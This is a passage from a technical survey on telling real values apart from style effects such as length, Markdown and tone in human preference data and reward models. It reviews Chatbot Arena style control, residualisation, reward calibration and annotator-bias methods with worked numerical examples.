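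Repeating the comparison with a second model's concept vectors matters most when a dimension matches the concept only weakly. The shared direction in Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.077 with one model's confidence vector. That vector has a cosine of 0.76 with the second model's confidence vector, so the shared direction's cosine with the second vector could have been anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71. With the second model's vectors, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity's match was no longer distinguishable from chance.

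The concepts also overlap. Eldagla and colleagues estimate that their 11 concepts span the equivalent of only about 3.5 independent directions, and that the five concerned with quality span about 1.5. A dimension that matches "helpfulness", "factuality" and "safety" may therefore have matched much the same thing three times. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the texts, or averaging the vectors from several models. Averaging should reduce the quirks of any one model, but it can't separate confidence from length if all the models make confident text longer.

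### Keeping the value and changing the style

A dimension that measures a value should give similar results when the same value appears in a different style. EVALUESTEER contains responses suited to this test, with opposite stances written in contrasting styles. Ghate and colleagues matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with prompts from PRISM. They varied the responses' length, warmth, reading difficulty and confidence. People who checked responses for ten core survey items judged 98.6% of the samples valid.

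Ghate and colleagues used these texts to test reward models and AI judges. They combined 18 sets of values, taken from real survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences, which gave 288 user profiles and 165,888 comparisons. Even the best model picked the right response less than 75% of the time when given a full profile, compared with over 99% when given only the relevant preferences. Without any profile, most of the models favoured verbose, cold and difficult text, as well as secular positions.

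An analyst can score the same kind of text on a latent dimension. Suppose that a dimension provisionally named "tradition" gives these scores:

| | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional reply | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Secular reply | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Changing the stance moves the score by 0.4, and changing the length moves it by 2.0. Naming the dimension after the stance would therefore be wrong, even though the traditional reply scores higher in both styles.

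In the EVALUESTEER texts, the reply meant to take the opposing side is sometimes only more neutral, as on abortion. A difference in score could then reflect whether a reply takes a position at all. GPT-4o wrote every reply, and no one in the study chose between replies based on their own preferences, so the test shows what a dimension responds to, not what annotators want.

### Checking annotators' positions

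When annotators disagree on a dimension, the analyst can also check whether each annotator keeps the same position when the style changes. Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every test score mixes the trait of interest with the method of measuring it. It cites a 1934 study in which schoolchildren were rated by their classmates. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test, so the ratings mostly reflected the use of classmates as raters.

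Their solution is to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Applied to preference data, the traits could be support for tradition and concern for the environment. The methods could be two sets of pairs. In set A, the response that expresses more of the value is always the longer one, and in set B it is always the shorter one. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

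- An annotator's position on a value in set A should correlate clearly with their position on the same value in set B.
- That correlation should be higher than the one between different values in different sets.
- It should also be higher than the one between different values in the same set.
- The values should be related to one another in the same way in both sets.

Suppose that annotators' positions on each value have variance v², their tastes for length have variance t², and all of these are unrelated. Someone who likes long answers will appear to support both values in set A and oppose both in set B. Ignoring random error, the correlations are

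same value, different sets: (v² − t²) / (v² + t²)

different values, same set: t² / (v² + t²)

If t is twice v, these come to −0.6 and 0.8, and the supposed values are mostly a preference for length. If v is twice t, they come to 0.6 and 0.2, which is what a real difference in values should produce.

Campbell and Fiske observe that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. A preference for longer responses interferes with measuring values, but a developer designing a control for response length needs to measure that preference.

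Survey answers provide a check from a very different method, since they do not involve choosing between responses. If a dimension really concerns tradition, annotators who score highly on it should also tend to say that religion or respect for authority matters to them. A weak correlation does not necessarily mean that the name is wrong, because random error in either measure lowers it. If the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.2 and 0.8, the analyst will observe about

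0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.24

A position estimated from a handful of conversations, as in PRISM, could plausibly have a reliability as low as 0.2. Marsh et al. recently extended Campbell and Fiske's approach with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly traits are related after allowing for measurement error.

Neither check on annotators works for a value they all hold equally, because there are no differences between people to correlate. To test a shared preference direction, the analyst has to rely on rewrites and on responses that vary value and style separately.

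## What do corrections for style remove, and what do they leave behind?

If a latent dimension fails one of these tests, an analyst can try removing the style feature to see what is left. Some corrections change the preference pairs or their embeddings before anyone extracts a dimension. Others include style as a variable in the model that predicts people's choices, or adjust a reward model's scores afterwards. The stage matters because adjusting reward scores doesn't change a principal component computed from the embeddings.

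### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, with one strength score for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, describes a second ranking that adds style to the same regression:

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · f )

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, f lists the differences in style between their responses, and γ holds one coefficient for each style feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each difference is relative:

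(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

A difference of 20 tokens counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalised the differences to make the coefficients comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
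| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, a response that is one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time. A response with one standard deviation more lists wins 51% of the time. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, while adding Markdown barely changes the coefficient for length.

This seems to conflict with the 19-point effect of Markdown that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena at equal length. However, unlike their estimate, LMSYS's regression also accounts for the model that wrote each response. The two analyses also used votes from different periods and measured formatting differently.

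Style control moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places with a control for length, eight with a control for Markdown, and six with both, so the effect of combined corrections isn't the sum of their separate effects.

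LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A response that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression's length coefficient would then include some of the effect of quality. The same would happen in the earlier example with length and a single value, where the longer response wins 60% of the time although annotators ignore length.

The site's operators have since extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), adding emoji counts and five categories of tone, which a language model assigned. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was close to zero for emojis, −0.043 for a negative tone and 0.029 for a very positive tone. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

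Tone is harder to separate from content than length is. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The "negative" category also includes slightly dismissive replies, so adjusting a ranking for tone removes part of the penalty for dismissing users.

LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes the extension for style. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such features are easy to add. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard from 2025 that controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

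Earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar regression to an AI judge's choices and set the length difference to zero to predict which response the judge would prefer if both were equally long. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the rise suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than the site's users did, though it doesn't show that the users were indifferent to length.

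An analyst can use the same regression to find a shared preference direction, by replacing the model strengths with the embedding difference:

P(A chosen) = σ( w · z + γ · f )

Embeddings also encode length, so w could absorb the length effect that γ is meant to capture. Penalising large weights in w but not in γ shifts that effect into γ. This leaves the pairs and embeddings unchanged.

### Residualising the embedding differences

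To clean the data before extracting a dimension, an analyst can residualise the embedding differences, which means subtracting the part that a regression on length predicts. With ℓ as the difference in length, the corrected difference is

z̃ = z − ( E[ℓz] / E[ℓ²] ) ℓ

Every coordinate of z̃ is then uncorrelated with ℓ. The step does not use the labels, and swapping A and B only reverses the sign of the result.

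In the two-feature example, length (L) has variance 9, the value (V) has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The regression predicts 0.1 units of value for each unit of length, so subtracting the prediction leaves V − 0.1L. This is the only direction left, so principal component analysis must return it.

| What annotators choose on | Accuracy of first component, uncorrected | After residualising on length |
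|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 61% | 90% |
| Length alone | 99% | 50% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The correction helps a great deal, but it doesn't recover V completely. Annotators chose on V alone, so a perfect measure of V would match 100% of their choices. The corrected score matches about 90% because the subtraction also removed the part of V that varied with length. Removing real value or quality information along with a correlated style feature is called over-control.

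If ρ is the correlation between the value and length, and both are jointly normal, the corrected score matches choices at a rate of

1 − arcsin(ρ)/π

At a correlation of 0.6 this is 80%, and at 0.9 it is 64%.

The mistakes also all go against the longer response. The corrected score deducts 0.1 for every unit of extra length, so it fails only when the longer response expresses more of the value, but by less than the deduction. It is wrong on 16% of the pairs that the longer response won and on none of the pairs that the shorter one won.

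Residualising on length alone can also leave another style feature dominating the first component. Suppose the responses also differ in formatting, with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with length. After the correction, formatting still has variance 3, against 0.91 for the value, so the first component is mostly formatting. The analyst can include several style features in the regression, but each one may remove more of the value.

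### Removing a direction learned from rewrites

*One Bias After Another* uses a different way to remove length from an embedding. Its researchers had a language model make correct answers to school mathematics questions more verbose, and averaged the embeddings of the verbose and concise versions separately. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then subtracted each embedding's component along p:

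φ̃ = φ − (p · φ) p

In the two-feature example, rewrites that changed only length would give a p of (1, 0). Subtracting that component removes L and leaves V intact, so the corrected score would match 100% of choices. V would still correlate with length at 0.3, because responses that express more of the value tend to be longer. An analyst who required a correlation of zero would wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

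Real rewrites change more than length, so the method won't work this cleanly. The researchers tested it on five reward models. In an older one, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer one, which had learned to penalise verbose answers, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark in Luo and colleagues' tests, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

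The method worked less well for the models' agreement with the user. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. They conclude that no single direction separates this bias from useful information.

They measured reward scores and did not extract latent dimensions. But their correction changes the embedding before the model computes a reward, so an analyst could apply it before principal component analysis or LoRe.

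### When length carries information

In the two-feature example, length was irrelevant to the annotators. *One Bias After Another* cites a different view from Hu and colleagues (2025), who hold that length bias is not merely a spurious correlation and who separate how desirable a response is from how much information it contains.

Suppose that length is the sum of useful information and padding, that the two vary independently and equally, and that annotators always choose the response with more information. Length alone then predicts 75% of choices. A perfect measure of information would predict 100%, but only 75% after residualising on length. The correction removes half of the variation in information, even though annotators never cared about length itself.

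Length can also correlate with qualities that few people would call style. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side, according to an AI judge, were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short responses might therefore also favour flattery.

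### Changing the pairs

Length-balanced sampling discards or reweights pairs until the longer response wins half the time. In the two-feature example, an analyst would have to drop about a third of the pairs that the longer response won.

After balancing, guessing that the longer response wins would be no better than chance. The chosen responses would still be longer by 0.26 units on average, down from 0.72, because the gap in length tended to be larger when the longer response won. Balancing affects methods that learn from choices, but it does almost nothing for methods that look for variation, because length would still have a variance of 8.7, compared with just under 1 for the value. The first principal component would lie within four degrees of pure length, slightly closer than before balancing.

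Another option is to add pairs instead of removing them. Kim and colleagues (AAAI 2026) create counterfactual training pairs for reward models. In some pairs, the responses have similar content but different lengths, and in others they have similar lengths but different content. A model trained on both kinds can learn the effects of length and content separately.

Adding pairs of responses with similar length reduces the share of variation in a principal component analysis that comes from length, while adding pairs with similar content increases it. An analyst looking for the response-variation direction should therefore add only pairs of similar length. Learning about human preferences also requires people to label the new pairs. If researchers assign the labels by design, the corrected model reflects their own view that length should not matter.

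Training on pairs constructed to vary one attribute has had modest results. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones. Average accuracy on a difficult benchmark of stylistic biases rose from 52.5% to 54.5%, and one model got slightly worse.

### Adjusting the reward score

Many corrections are designed to give developers a better reward model, not to help analysts interpret preference data. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains two reward heads on the same embedding, one to track length and the other to avoid it. Developers then discard the length head, but the shared embedding still has to contain information about length because that head relied on it. Length could therefore still be the first principal component of ODIN's embeddings.

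Huang and colleagues, in a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, calibrate a reward model after training. They estimate a smooth curve f for the reward that is typical at each length, using a regression that gives most weight to responses of similar length, and subtract it:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − f(len(y))

A curve can represent diminishing returns, where 50 extra words help a short answer but add nothing to a long one. FiMi-RM, another 2025 method, also fits a non-linear relation between length and reward. It does this with a small separate model and uses the result to correct the reward model.

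Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but correlations remained among responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the correlation after calibration was negative for the four strongest models, and for three of them it was larger in size than before. On school mathematics questions, it was positive for all five models and had grown for the four strongest.

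The likely reason is that prompts differ in how long an answer they need. Suppose requests for essays receive long answers with high rewards, and factual questions receive short answers with lower rewards. Reward then rises with length across the dataset, even if length makes no difference between two answers to the same question. Subtracting the overall curve of reward against length therefore penalises the longer answer within every prompt. In mathematics, the correction can instead favour longer answers, if hard problems lead to long answers with low rewards. Residualising embedding differences avoids this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

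Liu and colleagues edit the weights w of the final reward head. They estimate C, the covariance between the embedding and a learned measure of an attribute such as length, and then compute

w′ = w − λ ( w · C / C · C ) C

where λ sets the strength of the edit. They choose the λ that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a limit. For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct without using the labels.

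On a test set built from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred response, the edits raised the models' average accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 33% to about 51%, which is still close to chance. The test also has a weakness, because a model that always penalised style would do very well on it if it contains only votes that went against style. The gains on Liu and colleagues' other two benchmarks were smaller, at 8.3 and 6.9 points.

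### A bias term for each annotator

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, allow annotators to differ in how much they favour a feature. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers first declare a feature, such as being much longer than the other response, and set δ to 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest. Annotator k then chooses A with probability

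σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) + θₖ (δ_A − δ_B) )

where θₖ is how strongly that annotator favours the feature. Training estimates every θₖ along with the reward. When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the term disappears.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices determine the differences between annotators' θ values, provided that shared comparisons link the annotators together. The average remains undetermined, because an analyst could add some amount c to the reward of every long response and subtract c from every θₖ without changing the probability of any choice. No number of votes can therefore show whether long responses are better or everyone has the same bias towards length. Someone has to decide this on other grounds. By default, BA-DPO keeps long responses about as common as they were in the chat model's output before preference training.

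The test of the method used MultiPref, with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time. They preferred responses with Markdown to responses without it at almost the same rate. These are raw figures, so the one for length may include some of the effect of Markdown, and vice versa.

The smaller of two chat models wrote 289 tokens on average before preference training and 384 after ordinary DPO. BA-DPO reduced this to 335–341, removing about half the increase. R-DPO, an earlier method with a fixed length penalty, reduced it to 311.

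To judge which correction had gone too far, the researchers measured how accurately the trained model predicted held-out choices. After ordinary DPO, it was 12.6 points more accurate on pairs that differed greatly in length than on other pairs, which suggests it relied on length. With BA-DPO the gap was between 0 and 2 points. With R-DPO it was −4 points, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards short responses. This measure doesn't use the AI judge, whose scores for the larger model rose with length, but it can't show whether the annotators' original preference for length was a mistake.

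The individual estimates may be more useful for studying disagreement. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues assigned 60 simulated annotators biases towards responses signed with particular kinds of name. The estimated biases correlated with the assigned ones at 0.95 and 0.98. For real annotators, an analyst can treat each θₖ as that person's taste for a feature and look for disagreement about values in what remains.

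### Overcorrection and substitution

Bu and colleagues (2025) found that length balancing and two-head methods lowered accuracy and hurt performance on prompts that call for long answers. A correction that discounts length equally on every prompt will penalise a full answer to someone who asked for an essay.

*One Bias After Another* found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models. For each mathematics question, the researchers collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184) and a verbose correct answer (477). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. An unbiased model should do equally well with both correct versions. The oldest model performed at chance with the concise version and much better with the verbose one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models did worse with the verbose version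 than with the concise one.

Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, and the researchers suggest that this can create the opposite bias. A person might well find a 477-word answer to a school mathematics problem too long. It is harder to defend preferring a wrong answer because it is shorter, unless the rewriting introduced mistakes into some of the verbose answers.

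Correcting one style feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chat model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
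| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty did not change accuracy on multiple-choice questions or the model's tendency to give in to the user. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure to score highly moved from length to confidence. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping hedges reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

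Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift towards formatting. At its published strength, R-DPO cut responses to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of evaluation pairs can always tell a successful correction from one that has moved the bias or overcorrected. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome also depends on which chat model the developer trains. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two chat models, or to select among their responses, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the output. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence this requires.

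An analyst who only wants to name a dimension, not train a chat model, faces the same risk, because a dimension that no longer correlates with length may correlate with confidence or formatting instead. The analyst should repeat the style tests on the corrected dimension, including tests for features that the correction did not target.

Reusing a correction from another dataset is also risky. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that a rule of preferring neutral responses to informative ones matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A single coefficient for neutrality would have the wrong sign in one of the two datasets.

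### Choosing a correction for each leading direction

| Leading direction | Suitable correction | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Response variation | Residualise embedding differences on style, or remove directions learned from rewrites | Style covariates, calibrated rewards, edits to the reward head and annotator terms, none of which changes the embeddings |
| Shared preference | Fit style covariates together with the preference direction | Calibrating the reward score afterwards, which leaves the fitted direction unchanged |
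| Disagreement | Give each annotator a separate weight on each style feature | One style weight for everybody, which leaves differences in taste in the data |

Covariates have an advantage over residualising for the shared preference direction. In the two-feature example, a regression that includes both length and the value gives length no weight and leaves the value intact, which avoids the drop from 100% to 90%. This depends on the embeddings representing the value clearly enough for the regression to estimate its effect.

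Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones. The average preference for length is zero, so a single coefficient would correct nothing, but annotators could still disagree about length more than anything else. Separate weights would capture this disagreement, and the analyst should keep them and report them as differences in taste.

Analysts should publish the leading dimension and its accuracy both with and without the correction, because readers who see only the corrected figure have no reason to suspect that the correction may have removed something people wanted. Every correction makes an assumption about whether the variation that length shares with a value belongs to length or to the value, and Ferrara and colleagues' proof shows that choices alone can't always settle this. If accuracy falls to chance after the correction, as it does when the two-feature annotators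 choose based on length, nothing supports naming the dimension after a value. If the dimension and its accuracy hardly change, length probably doesn't explain the dimension. A fall from 100% to 75%, as in the example with information and padding, could mean either that the correction removed a bias or that it removed something people wanted.
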